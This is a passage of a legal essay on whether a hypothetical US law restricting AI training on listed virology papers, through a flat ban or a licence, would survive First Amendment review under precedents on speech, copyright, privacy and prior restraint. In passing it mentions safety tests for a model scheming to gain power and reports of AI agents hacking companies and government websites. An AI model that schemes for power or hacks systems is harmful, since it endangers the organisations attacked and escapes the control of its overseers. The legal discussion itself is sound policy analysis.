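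In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), the Court applied the rule in a much harder case. A sheriff's department had prepared a report that named a rape victim and left it in the press room, where a reporter-trainee copied it. The newspaper printed her name, she sued, and a jury awarded her $100,000. The Court reversed the award, partly because the Florida law punished only mass media, not a neighbour who spread the name maliciously. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Court protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally recorded phone call between two union negotiators. An unknown person had made the recording, and the host had played no part in it.

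The papers on the government's list are truthful, as far as anyone knows, and people obtain them lawfully. How viruses spread is a matter of public significance. If Congress punished a journal for reprinting a listed paper, these cases would nearly settle the question in the journal's favor, although preventing a pandemic is more likely to count as an interest of the highest order than any interest the states asserted in those cases.

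The sample statute does not punish publication, however. *Bartnicki* is the phone-call case that Krause cited for the difference between delivering a recording and using its contents. The majority said the federal wiretap law's clause on use forbids, for example, a company from using a rival's intercepted call to create a competing product. Training a model on a text is closer to that use than to playing a tape on the radio.

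A developer could answer that the clause on use concerned stolen conversations, while the papers are public. The developer could add that in *Sorrell*, ten years later, the Court cited *Bartnicki* in support of the right to use information. But Kennedy was discussing people who wanted to use information in order to speak. The press cases therefore add little to *Sorrell* for a developer whose training doesn't lead to speech, though they give the vaccine laboratory a useful second line of precedent.

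### The government's argument that it targets a capability

A government lawyer would ask for intermediate scrutiny under *O'Brien*, arguing that the sample statute is a safety rule for machines. The lawyer would say it is aimed at a capability that appears only when a large model processes many virology papers.

The Supreme Court has sometimes treated a law that singles out certain content as content-neutral because its purpose was unrelated to that content. In *Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), it did this for a zoning rule on adult cinemas because the city was worried about crime and property values, not about the films. The government could similarly argue that a more dangerous model is a side effect of the papers. But the Court has mostly limited this reasoning to sex businesses, and in *Reed* it held that a law that is content-based on its face gets strict scrutiny even if its purpose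 is innocent. *Renton* also differs because the harm to the cinemas' neighbours didn't depend on what viewers learned from the films. A model becomes more dangerous by learning what the papers report, so the government can't explain the harm without mentioning their content.

Paradis identifies precedents that are more promising for the government. Federal appeals courts have applied the *O'Brien* test to instructions, and have let governments punish people for distributing instructions on evading taxes, making illegal drugs and committing murder for hire. A paper that describes how to change a virus might count as instructions. But many of the listed papers only report what certain mutations do, and the people in the instruction cases were distributing material, often to customers they expected to break the law. Paradis favours strict scrutiny for laws on language models, but adds that some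 laws have survived it in national security cases.

The government could cite *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law barring app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, gave up control. The Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied. It found the law content-neutral because Congress wanted to stop China from collecting personal data on some 170 million American users, a concern that did not depend on what the videos were about. The Court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, and it deferred to Congress's predictions about what China might do.

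The TikTok case would help the government defend several parts of the sample statute. Congress had named a single company, and the Court accepted this because TikTok posed a particular risk. A rule that applies only to developers of large models should be no harder to defend. The Court also let Congress act on a danger that had not yet materialised.

*TikTok* doesn't help the government defend the list, though. The government's second reason for the law, that China might secretly change which videos Americans saw, was much harder to call content-neutral. The Court avoided that question by finding that Congress would have passed the law just to protect Americans' data. The sample statute has no comparable reason unrelated to content. If Congress feared only the size of a model or the theft of its weights, it wouldn't need a list of virology papers. Even in *TikTok*, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote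 separately that he had serious reservations about calling the law content-neutral.

The government could cite *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, in which the Court applied intermediate scrutiny to a Texas age-verification law that singled out sexual material by name. The majority reasoned that Texas could keep that material from children because they have no right to see it, and regarded checking adults' ages as an ordinary part of doing so. But no comparable group lacks the right to read a virology paper. Texas also let any adult see everything after proving their age, while the flat version of the sample statute gives a developer no way to qualify.

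The Supreme Court's latest decision on the line between conduct and speech, *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), went against the government. Colorado defended its ban on conversion therapy as a rule about how professionals treat patients, and both lower courts accepted this and applied minimal scrutiny, according to *The First Amendment in Therapy*. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that the ban burdened speech only incidentally, according to Haynes Boone's *Supreme Court Holds Strict Scrutiny Applies to Colorado Conversion Therapy Law* (2026). Kaley Chiles only talked with her clients, so the state had no separate conduct to regulate. The Court had reasoned similarly about teaching international law to banned groups in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). SCOTUSblog reported that the justices strongly hinted Colorado's ban would fail strict scrutiny in the lower courts.

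*Chiles* makes it harder for any government to win by calling its law a regulation of conduct. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, warned that it might leave medical treatments that consist of speech "effectively unregulatable", as quoted in CAFE's *SCOTUS Ruling Dooms Conversion Therapy Ban*. But the decision has two limits that matter for training. First, a developer runs thousands of processors for weeks, which the government can point to as the conduct it is regulating. Second, Colorado's law let counsellors express one view but not the other. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote that she agreed with the majority because the law regulated speech based on viewpoint, Reason (2026) reported. A law that covered a whole subject without favouring a viewpoint might leave those two justices more room to rule for the government.

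### Copyright already limits what developers may train on

If strict scrutiny applied to every law that keeps a text out of training data, much of copyright law would be at risk of being struck down. Copyright owners sue developers for training on their books and articles, and judges decide these cases without asking the government to prove a compelling interest. A government lawyer would reasonably ask why Congress may restrict training to protect publishers' income but not to protect people from a pandemic.

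The Supreme Court explained copyright's special position in *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003), which upheld a law adding twenty years to most copyrights. The Constitution itself authorises Congress to grant copyrights, and the Framers thought that paying writers would produce more speech. Copyright also has two built-in protections for speech. It covers an author's words but not the facts or ideas they convey, and it permits fair use, which lets people copy for purposes such as criticism, teaching and research. The Court held that courts need not apply further First Amendment scrutiny so long as Congress leaves these "traditional contours" alone.

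*Golan v. Holder* (2012) is more useful to the government. In 1994 Congress gave copyright protection to many foreign works that Americans had been free to copy and perform, including Prokofiev's *Peter and the Wolf*. Conductors and others who had relied on free use of the works sued and lost. So Congress may sometimes restrict the use of a work that anyone could use before. But the conductors could still use the facts and ideas in the works, and fair use still applied.

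The sample statute lacks both protections. Copyright might stop a developer from copying a virologist's article, but it would let the developer train on someone else's account of the same discovery. The statute targets the discovery itself, so an independent paper that reported it in different words would also go on the list. The statute also has no exception comparable to fair use. Its purpose is to make certain knowledge less available to models, not to reward anyone for writing.

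Fair use also limits how far copyright restricts training. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled that training language models on books was fair use on the facts before them. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup called the training highly transformative, but refused to excuse the company for building a permanent library from millions of pirated copies. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had offered too little evidence that its models harmed the market for their books. He added that training without permission would be unlawful in many cases.

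The two judges disagreed over a comparison that also matters for the First Amendment. Alsup likened the authors' complaint to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well might produce competing books. Chhabria rejected the comparison because one person with a trained model can produce countless competing works. A judge who agreed with Alsup would more readily see a training ban as a burden on something like reading. Chhabria's reply resembles the argument that a model poses risks that a human reader does not.

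Neither ruling binds other courts. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz*, so the fair-use ruling in that case was not appealed. The fair-use ruling in *Kadrey* did not resolve a claim that Meta had shared books with others while downloading them. According to *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026), in June 2026 the Third Circuit became the first appeals court to hear arguments on fair use and AI training.

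That case involved Ross Intelligence, a start-up that built a search engine for court decisions. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and several passages from judicial opinions graded by how well they answered it. The contractors based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters adds to opinions on its Westlaw service. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas found that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes. His ruling was the first in America to decide whether using works as AI training data was fair use, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*.

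The Third Circuit affirmed in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* on 29 September 2026. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had used the headnotes for much the same purpose as Thomson Reuters and wanted to replace Westlaw. She noted that Ross's system was not generative, since it only returned passages from existing opinions. Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reported that Ross has asked the full court to rehear the case.

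Lawyers expect other courts to test the ruling in generative AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, thinks developers should be worried (Madigan 2026, *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied merger, the doctrine that denies copyright when there are only a few ways to express an idea. That criticism also matters for the First Amendment, because merger helps keep ideas free, and the Supreme Court gave that freedom as one reason for exempting copyright from further scrutiny. If courts let copyright protect something close to the ideas themselves, the exemption becomes harder to justify.

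The government can cite *Ross* to show that a court can hold a company liable for what it used to train a model, even when the model never shows the material to anyone. But the appeals court was asked only whether the headnotes were original and whether the use was fair, so it did not need to decide how the First Amendment would treat a law that singled out training material by subject.

### Faceprints and other limits based on privacy

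Privacy law gives the government a closer analogy, because it can restrict what software does with material anyone can view. Clearview AI copied more than three billion photographs from the internet and calculated a faceprint for each face, a set of numbers that distinguishes it from others. Police could then upload a picture of a stranger and find matching photographs. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 forbids companies to collect faceprints without the person's written consent. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview in 2020.

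Clearview argued that it had a First Amendment right to analyse public photographs. In August 2021, Judge Pamela McLean Meyerson of the Cook County Circuit Court accepted that its work had some First Amendment protection, since making faceprints was a step towards giving users information. But she found the Illinois law content-neutral and applied intermediate scrutiny. She held that the state had an important interest in protecting people from the secret collection of data they can't change, and that requiring consent did not burden Clearview more than necessary, even though it wanted to run a business using billions of faces without consent. The case settled in 2022, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

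*ACLU v. Clearview AI* is probably the best precedent for upholding the sample statute. Clearview could look at the photographs, just as a developer can read the papers, and the law stopped it only from turning them into numbers. The government can argue that if a state may forbid that calculation, Congress may forbid training.

The laws again differ in what triggers them. Illinois protects a face in a wedding photograph and a face at a protest equally, and a faceprint identifies a person without recording anything they have said. The person can also consent. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill on personal data and copyrighted works follows this pattern, so it would have a much better chance of intermediate scrutiny than the sample statute. The sample statute protects nobody's privacy and doesn't let even a willing author permit a model to learn from a listed paper.

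*Sorrell* also weakens any comparison with privacy law. Kennedy suggested that Vermont might have been able to defend a law that kept the prescription records confidential in nearly all circumstances. A privacy law is easier to defend when it restricts more uses. Congress can't broaden the sample statute in that way without stopping people from reading and sharing published science, which would bring the statute directly under *Reed* and the press cases.

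The government's argument from *Clearview*, like the comparison with aeronautical charts, works better for datasets than for papers, because a table of viral sequences is more like a collection of faceprints than like an essay. But the agency would still have chosen the table for what it shows about viruses. Assuming the First Amendment applies, a court would probably apply strict scrutiny to the ban on papers and could plausibly apply intermediate scrutiny to the ban on datasets.

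## Whether a training ban is a prior restraint

Both versions of the sample statute cover the same papers, so a judge would choose between strict and intermediate scrutiny in the same way for each. The flat ban punishes a developer after it trains on the papers, while the licence version makes every developer wait for an agency's decision first. Courts are stricter with laws that make people wait for permission, and they can strike down a licensing scheme even when they would uphold a flat ban on the same activity.

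### Where the rule comes from

England required printers to get a licence until 1695. William Blackstone, an English jurist whose *Commentaries* early American lawyers read closely, later wrote that a free press means freedom from restraint before publication, not from punishment afterwards. Many of the Founders shared his rejection of prior restraint, according to Teaching American History's *Near v. Minnesota*.

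The Supreme Court made the rule against prior restraints part of First Amendment law in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). Jay Near published *The Saturday Press*, an antisemitic Minneapolis weekly that claimed to be campaigning for reform. *Prior Restraint of Expression* recounts that the paper vilified the mayor and the police chief, among others, during Prohibition. A judge shut it down under a 1925 state law that treated a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. The Supreme Court reversed that order 5–4. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that the officials could sue for libel, but that Minnesota could not suppress future issues because past ones had been scandalous. He allowed a few exceptions, such as a wartime order against printing the sailing dates of troop ships.

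A prior restraint does more damage than a later penalty. Someone who faces only a penalty can publish, let the public judge, and argue the law to a jury later. A restraint keeps the words from everyone until a judge lifts it, and the judge has to guess what harm they would do. Licensing officials also have an incentive to block too much, because they take the blame for a dangerous item they let through and hear little about a harmless one they stop.

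Another difference is that a person may usually ignore an unconstitutional licensing law and challenge it when prosecuted, but must usually obey an unconstitutional injunction (a judge's order) until a court lifts it. Two cases about one civil rights march show this. On Good Friday 1963, Martin Luther King Jr., Fred Shuttlesworth and others marched in Birmingham, Alabama, without the permit that a city ordinance required and in defiance of an injunction against marching. In 1967 the Supreme Court upheld King's conviction for disobeying the injunction. It did not decide whether the injunction was constitutional, because the marchers should have asked a court to lift it first. Two years later it overturned Shuttlesworth's conviction for marching without a permit, because the ordinance gave officials too much discretion.

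In *Alexander v. United States* (1993), the Court distinguished a prior restraint from a harsh penalty. Ferris Alexander owned a chain of adult shops and theatres in Minnesota. A jury convicted him of racketeering for selling obscene magazines and videotapes, and the judge made him forfeit his businesses and almost $9 million. Alexander argued that the forfeiture was a prior restraint because it closed his shops and seized stock that nobody had found obscene. The Court disagreed. It defined prior restraints as orders "forbidding certain communications when issued in advance" of those communications. Alexander had lost his property for past crimes, and he could open another bookshop the next day with money that didn't come from them.

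### What the Pentagon Papers case held

In June 1971 *The New York Times* began printing extracts from a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War, and *The Washington Post* soon followed. The government asked the courts to stop them. In *New York Times v. United States* the Supreme Court ruled six to three for the newspapers, about two weeks after a judge first ordered the *Times* to stop.

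The Court's joint opinion is only three paragraphs long. It says that any prior restraint carries a heavy presumption against it and that the government had not overcome that presumption. It doesn't say what would have been enough. All nine justices also wrote separately. The test that lawyers usually quote comes from Justice Potter Stewart, whose opinion only Justice Byron White joined. Stewart voted for the newspapers because he could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Mark and Scher overstate the authority of those words by crediting them to the joint opinion and treating them as the rule, although no other test from the case has been more influential.

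In their separate opinions, White and Justice Thurgood Marshall also relied on the fact that Congress had not passed a law allowing such injunctions. White added that the government might still be able to prosecute the newspapers after publication. A training ban would come from Congress, so the government could argue that it had the authorization the Nixon administration lacked.

### The hydrogen bomb article

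The government did have a statute eight years later, when it tried to stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had prepared the article for *The Progressive*, a political monthly. He and his editors said his information was already public, and they wanted to show that official secrecy gave Americans a false sense of security. In late February 1979 the managing editor asked the Department of Energy to check the article's technical details. The department replied that much of the text was secret and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, and the government sued on 8 March.

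Its case rested on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The act defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, except what the government has declassified. It forbids anyone to disclose such data with reason to believe that this will injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and it lets the government ask a judge for an injunction. James Goodale, who had been the *Times*'s general counsel during the Pentagon Papers case, explained in *'Born Classified'* (1979) that this was unusual because any information that fitted the definition was secret from the moment Morland worked it out. The government did not have to show that anyone had classified or leaked it.

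On 26 March 1979, Judge Robert Warren granted the injunction in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* The government had argued that it could restrain information from public sources if someone combined it into something dangerous. Warren partly accepted this. He acknowledged that some of the facts were scattered through published works, but thought that Morland had needed skill to pick out the relevant ones. As an example of what a capable person can infer, he mentioned G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. But Warren also found that the article contained concepts vital to the bomb that did not appear in the public literature.

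The judge worried that the article would help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb faster by steering it away from "blind alleys". He did not think that anyone could use it to build one in a basement, since that takes a large industry and many scientists. Only five countries had hydrogen bombs more than a quarter of a century after the first American test, which suggested to him that the secret was hard to find. He also reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but that a later court could correct that error, whereas wrongly letting it publish might lead to nuclear war.

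Warren held that the government had met Stewart's test, which he correctly attributed to two justices. His findings do not easily support that holding. Stewart required certainty of immediate damage, but Warren found that the article "could" speed up a weapons programme, a process that takes years. His comparison of the two mistakes depends on how bad the worst outcome would be and hardly at all on how likely it is. A government could use the same reasoning to defend a licence requirement for pandemic-related training, or a restriction based on fear of almost any other catastrophe.

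In June the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, arguing that the information was already public. Officials had mistakenly declassified two government reports, which then sat for several years on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory. At least one of them revealed all three key concepts. Newspapers and *Encyclopedia Americana* had also printed related material. Warren kept the injunction in place in his second opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). He held that an accidental release did not put the reports in the public domain, and that the articles were too vague and speculative to match Morland's.

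According to *Wrestling with Leviathan*, the magazine's own account, on 16 September a small Madison newspaper, *The Press Connection*, printed the full text of a letter to a senator from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer. The letter described what Hansen believed was the secret and included a diagram. The government dropped its case the next day but said it might still prosecute those responsible. An appeals court vacated the injunction without ruling on whether Warren was right. The restraint had lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. The magazine published the article that November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*.

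*Progressive* gives the sample statute's defenders an argument that the Pentagon Papers case doesn't. Training a model on thousands of papers draws scattered information together, and the government fears that the model will combine findings that no single author has combined. Courts have often accepted that harmless facts can become dangerous in combination, an idea lawyers call the mosaic theory, but mainly to let the government keep its own records secret, as the Supreme Court did in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). Judges have rarely used the theory to stop people from publishing what they gathered from public sources, but Warren came close. He also mentioned a warning from the Federation of American Scientists that genetic engineering might one day produce "means of destruction that ought not be published".

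But the case is a poor precedent for a ban on published science. Warren insisted in both opinions that a vital part of Morland's article was not public. Under the sample statute, every paper is public by definition, and not because an official released it by mistake. Warren could also read the finished article, while an agency deciding whether to permit a training run would have to predict the abilities of a model that does not yet exist. Finally, a trial judge's ruling binds no other court, even when no one has vacated it.

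### When the government may require a licence

Injunctions deal with one speaker at a time. The licence version would apply to everyone, as film censorship once did. In 1962 Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed a film without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state admitted that the board would have approved the film, but convicted him anyway. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). It did not forbid film licensing altogether, but held that a censor must follow three rules:

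1. The censor must go to court to stop a film, and must prove there that the First Amendment does not protect it.
2. Any restraint before a judge rules must be brief and must only keep things as they are.
3. The judge must decide promptly.

Maryland's system failed because the exhibitor had to appeal, and nothing guaranteed a quick decision. In an earlier case, clearing a film on appeal had taken six months.

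The Court relaxed these rules for some business licences in *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990). Dallas required a licence for adult bookshops, cinemas and similar businesses. City inspectors had to approve the premises first, but the city set no deadline for them to do so. The Court found the scheme defective. Three justices, whose opinion decided which safeguards were required, thought that Dallas needed a deadline and prompt access to a court, but did not have to start the court case or carry the burden of proof. They reasoned that the city was checking buildings and applicants rather than judging films, and that someone whose livelihood depends on a licence has a strong incentive to sue for it.

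The government has even more latitude when a permit requirement has nothing to do with content. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), campaigners for legal marijuana challenged a rule that required a permit for any park event with more than fifty people. Officials could refuse a permit for reasons such as a double booking or unpaid damage from an earlier event. The Court unanimously upheld the rule and held that *Freedman* did not apply, because the park district was allocating space without regard to what anyone said. The Court still required standards clear enough to guide officials and to let a judge check their decisions, so Mark and Scher go slightly too far when they conclude that content-neutral licensing needs no procedural safeguards.

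| Scheme | What needs permission | What the official considers | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Freedman* | Showing any film | The film's content | Censor must sue and prove its case, with a brief restraint and a prompt ruling |
| *FW/PBS* | Running a sexually oriented business | The premises and the applicant | A deadline and prompt access to a court |
| *Thomas* | Holding a large event in a park | Space, safety and past damage | Clear standards that a court can apply |
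| Licence version | Training a large model on listed research | The statute does not say | The statute provides none |

### The flat version

A flat ban on training is probably not a prior restraint. Under *Alexander*, the term covers orders and licences that stop particular communications in advance, not statutes that threaten a penalty. If it covered those statutes, nearly every criminal law that affects speech would be a prior restraint. Even a requirement that a convicted company delete the model would probably count as a penalty, like the forfeiture of Alexander's shops.

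Mark and Scher are less sure. They define a classic prior restraint as any government prohibition on publishing private speech, by statute or court order, and they warn that outright bans on AI development would come dangerously close to one if the First Amendment protects AI. They cite *Alexander* for this definition, but the definition in *Alexander* is narrower.

They have a practical point, however. Freedman could test the law by showing his film because he risked only a small fine. A company won't test a ban by spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run if a court might later order it to destroy the result. A heavy penalty would deter it almost as well as an injunction. But calling the ban a prior restraint would add little to the developer's remedy, which is to sue before training, as the first section described, and argue that the ban fails strict scrutiny.

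A flat ban would raise the same prior-restraint question as a licence if Congress let the government seek an injunction against a planned training run, as the Atomic Energy Act does for disclosures. A developer ordered not to start training would have to obey while it appealed. Leaving out the injunction provision might not prevent such orders. Judge Warren thought he could have stopped *The Progressive* from publishing without any statute, because the danger was so great.

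### The licence version

The licence version is a prior restraint if the First Amendment covers training. As written, it would almost certainly fail, because it lets the agency give permission but sets no standards or deadline and provides no right to a prompt hearing. Judge Fletcher found the same faults in the encryption rules in *Bernstein*.

Careful drafters could fix much of this. Congress could require the agency to decide within thirty days and let it refuse only if the developer could not keep the model's weights secure or stop the model from helping users design pathogens. It could also make the agency defend each refusal in an expedited court case. The scheme would then resemble the one in Dallas, with better procedure. The subject of the material would determine who needs a licence, but the official would examine the applicant's precautions rather than judge individual papers.

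The government would prefer to rely on *Thomas*, but the list makes that difficult. Everyone who brings more than fifty people to a Chicago park needs a permit, whatever they plan to discuss, while a developer needs this licence only for papers on certain aspects of pathogens. A rule requiring permission to train any model above a certain size would be much closer to *Thomas*, but it would no longer be a rule about published science.

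Even then, good procedure might not be enough. *Freedman* concerned boards that looked for obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect, so the safeguards were meant to ensure that censors stopped only unprotected films. A virology paper is protected. If training on it is protected too, a quick and fair hearing would not by itself justify a refusal. The agency would need a reason strong enough to justify a prior restraint, and a court might well apply Stewart's test. The agency would then have to show for each refusal that the particular training run would lead directly to serious harm, and an estimate that models in general are becoming more dangerous would not be enough.

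Courts thus apply a stricter rule to a licensing requirement than to a flat ban, even though the licensing requirement restricts the vaccine laboratory less. The laboratory could apply for a licence and would probably get one, while a flat ban would forbid its work outright. Courts accept this because a general ban treats everyone alike and needs the support of a legislature, whereas an official who grants licences can favour friends and punish critics. A laboratory that needed a licence might hesitate to criticise the agency's pandemic policy. Still, a judge who saw a well-drafted licensing requirement as the milder option would have some reason not to punish Congress for offering it.

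### Whether it matters that anyone may still publish

The government can reply that nobody needs a licence to print, post, translate or discuss a listed paper, and that *The Progressive* could still publish one. *Near*, the Pentagon Papers case and *Progressive* all involved people who had something ready to publish. The *Alexander* definition covers "communications", and on the government's view a training run communicates nothing to anyone.

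This reply is close to conclusive against the papers' authors but weaker against developers, because censors have often controlled the means of making speech. The English licensing laws required approval for books and also limited the number of printers and presses. A modern law that let people write anything but required a permit to run a press would plainly be a prior restraint, even though an idle press communicates nothing either.

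Some permits for preparatory steps are lawful, though. Scientists must register with the federal government before they work with certain dangerous pathogens, which stops some from doing experiments they would have published. In 2022 a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a rule that required a permit and a fee for commercial filming in national parks. The majority accepted that the First Amendment protects film-making but thought that filming, unlike speaking, does not itself communicate with anyone. The court relied partly on the government's ownership of the land, and the government does not own the developer's servers.

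The Supreme Court's best guidance on where to draw the line is *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), in which a mayor had broad discretion over permits for newspaper racks on city sidewalks. The Court allowed the newspaper to challenge the whole scheme because the permits were closely enough tied to expression, or to conduct commonly associated with it, to create a real risk of censorship. It contrasted them with building permits, which a mayor could in theory use against a newspaper but which are poorly suited to censorship.

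A licence to train a general chatbot on scientific papers looks more like a permit for a newspaper rack, because many people now get information from chatbots and the agency would choose which subjects they could be trained on. An agency that could refuse permission for virology could later be given power over climate science. A licence to train a protein model on viral sequences looks more like registration for laboratory work. The reply therefore succeeds or fails for much the same reasons as the argument over coverage, and it is again more persuasive for datasets than for papers.

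### Secret research and licensed models

Mark and Scher discuss two policies that bear on this distinction. The first would classify research on AI methods, much as the Atomic Energy Act classifies nuclear data, so that scientists could not publish it without clearance. They call the clearance requirement a classic prior restraint and expect courts to demand proof of direct, immediate and irreparable damage. They add that labelling research as secret would not itself be a restraint. The Pentagon Papers were classified long before the *Times* had them, and the constitutional problem arose only when the government tried to stop the *Times* from publishing them.

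The other policy, "approval regulation", is their licensing scheme for powerful models. They call it an administrative prior restraint but think it could survive a First Amendment challenge with the usual safeguards. In their view, safety tests check for dangerous conduct, such as a model scheming to gain power, and do not censor opinions. They contrast this with DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. But they admit that conduct and opinion are hard to separate in a system that mostly produces text, that tests for biological risks will probably depend on content, and that safety training can change a model's political slant.

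The sample statute falls between their two policies. It requires a licence, as approval regulation does, but an agency decides what needs one based on the subject of the research, as in a classification scheme. Their optimism about licensing rests mainly on tests that apply to every powerful model, so it doesn't extend easily to a list of virology papers. They could fairly reply that the statute is gentler than classification because it leaves the research in print.

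They also wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI, and that courts would want hard evidence. AI agents have since hacked companies and government websites, as Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. A government lawyer could now cite those incidents, but they show what agents do with computers and provide little evidence about whether training on a virology paper makes a pandemic more likely.

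### Lawsuits to stop AI development

A lawsuit that cites those incidents could bring the question before a judge without any new statute. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. They want a court order stopping the companies from developing or deploying new models, Swenson reported. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) mentions both bioweapons and cyberattacks. The groups rely on California's law against unfair business practices and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Minnesota also labelled Jay Near's newspaper a public nuisance.

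Governments have made similar requests. In September, Florida's attorney general asked a state court to temporarily bar OpenAI from building new models without independent safeguards (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The attorney general argues in the motion that OpenAI's leaders have publicly endorsed such limits and "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". Claims Journal reported that OpenAI later said it had paused training its most capable models until they had more safeguards, and that the motion was still pending in mid-November. Eight other states want an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values.

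If a judge granted any of these requests, the companies could argue that the order was a prior restraint. Being private parties would not help the non-profits, because a judge's order restrains speech no matter who asks for it. The Supreme Court applied this principle in 1971 when it struck down an injunction that an estate agent had won against neighbourhood activists who were handing out leaflets about him.

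The companies would find it harder to show that an order to stop building models forbids communication. In *Madsen v. Women's Health Center* (1994), a case about protests outside a Florida abortion clinic, the Court said that an injunction is not a prior restraint merely because it affects speech. If an injunction is content-neutral, a judge considers whether it burdens more speech than necessary. An order to halt all advanced models would apply regardless of what the models had learned, so under *Madsen* it might avoid the heavy presumption in the Pentagon Papers case, though its breadth would be a serious problem. An order against training on listed virology papers would be far narrower, but the plaintiffs could not claim that it was content-neutral.

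## Whether a ban could be shown to be necessary

A judge applying strict scrutiny to the sample statute would start with the government's reason for it. Preventing a pandemic is plainly a compelling interest, so the dispute would be about whether models trained on listed research make a pandemic more likely, whether the ban would reduce that danger, and how much harmless research it would stop. The Supreme Court has sometimes accepted the government's predictions on such questions and sometimes required proof.

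### Prediction or proof

The government would rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly give "material support" to foreign groups the government has designated as terrorist. In 2001 Congress extended the law to cover "expert advice or assistance", according to MTSU's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*. An American human rights group wanted to teach one designated group, the Kurdistan Workers' Party, to pursue its aims peacefully through international law. The Court ruled against the Americans, six to three, reasoning that even peaceful training could free a group's other resources for violence and make the group look legitimate. The majority deferred to Congress and the executive without an extensive record of concrete evidence, according to Justia's *Material Support of Terrorist Organizations*. Justice Breyer and two colleagues dissented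 because they wanted specific evidence that such advice would harm national security, according to EBSCO.

The developer would answer with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the video game case that Judge Bates cited in *Sandvig*. California had banned selling or renting violent games to minors. The state admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between the games and harm, but argued that a legislature may predict such a link when studies conflict. Justice Scalia, writing for five justices, replied that courts accept such predictions for content-neutral laws, which get intermediate scrutiny. Under strict scrutiny, the government bears the risk of uncertainty, so "ambiguous proof will not suffice".

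The studies California cited mostly found correlations, and the effects were tiny. In one, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". The state's main expert admitted that Bugs Bunny cartoons had the same effects as violent games.

The sample statute has stakes like those in *Holder*, but it regulates people more like those in *Brown*. The Americans in *Holder* wanted to work directly with a designated foreign group, and the law left them free to speak in the group's favour on their own. A vaccine laboratory in Ohio works with no such group. A judge would probably defer to the government on what terrorists or hostile states want and can do, since much of that evidence is secret. But the judge has less reason to take an official's word for what a model learns from a virology paper, because scientists can test that openly.

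The government could also argue that even a small reduction in the risk of millions of deaths is worth a great deal. Four justices reasoned similarly in *Dennis v. United States* (1951), when the Court upheld the convictions of Communist Party leaders. They asked whether the gravity of the evil, "discounted by its improbability", justified the restriction. The Court has since moved away from that approach. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government may punish someone for advocating a crime only if the speaker means to bring it about imminently and is likely to succeed. And in *Brown* the Court denied that a state has a compelling interest in "each marginal percentage point" of progress towards its goal.

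But that remark was about teenagers who still managed to buy games, and cutting the risk of a pandemic by a percentage point is worth far more. A judge would probably accept a modest reduction in risk if the government could show that it was real.

### What AI adds to the danger

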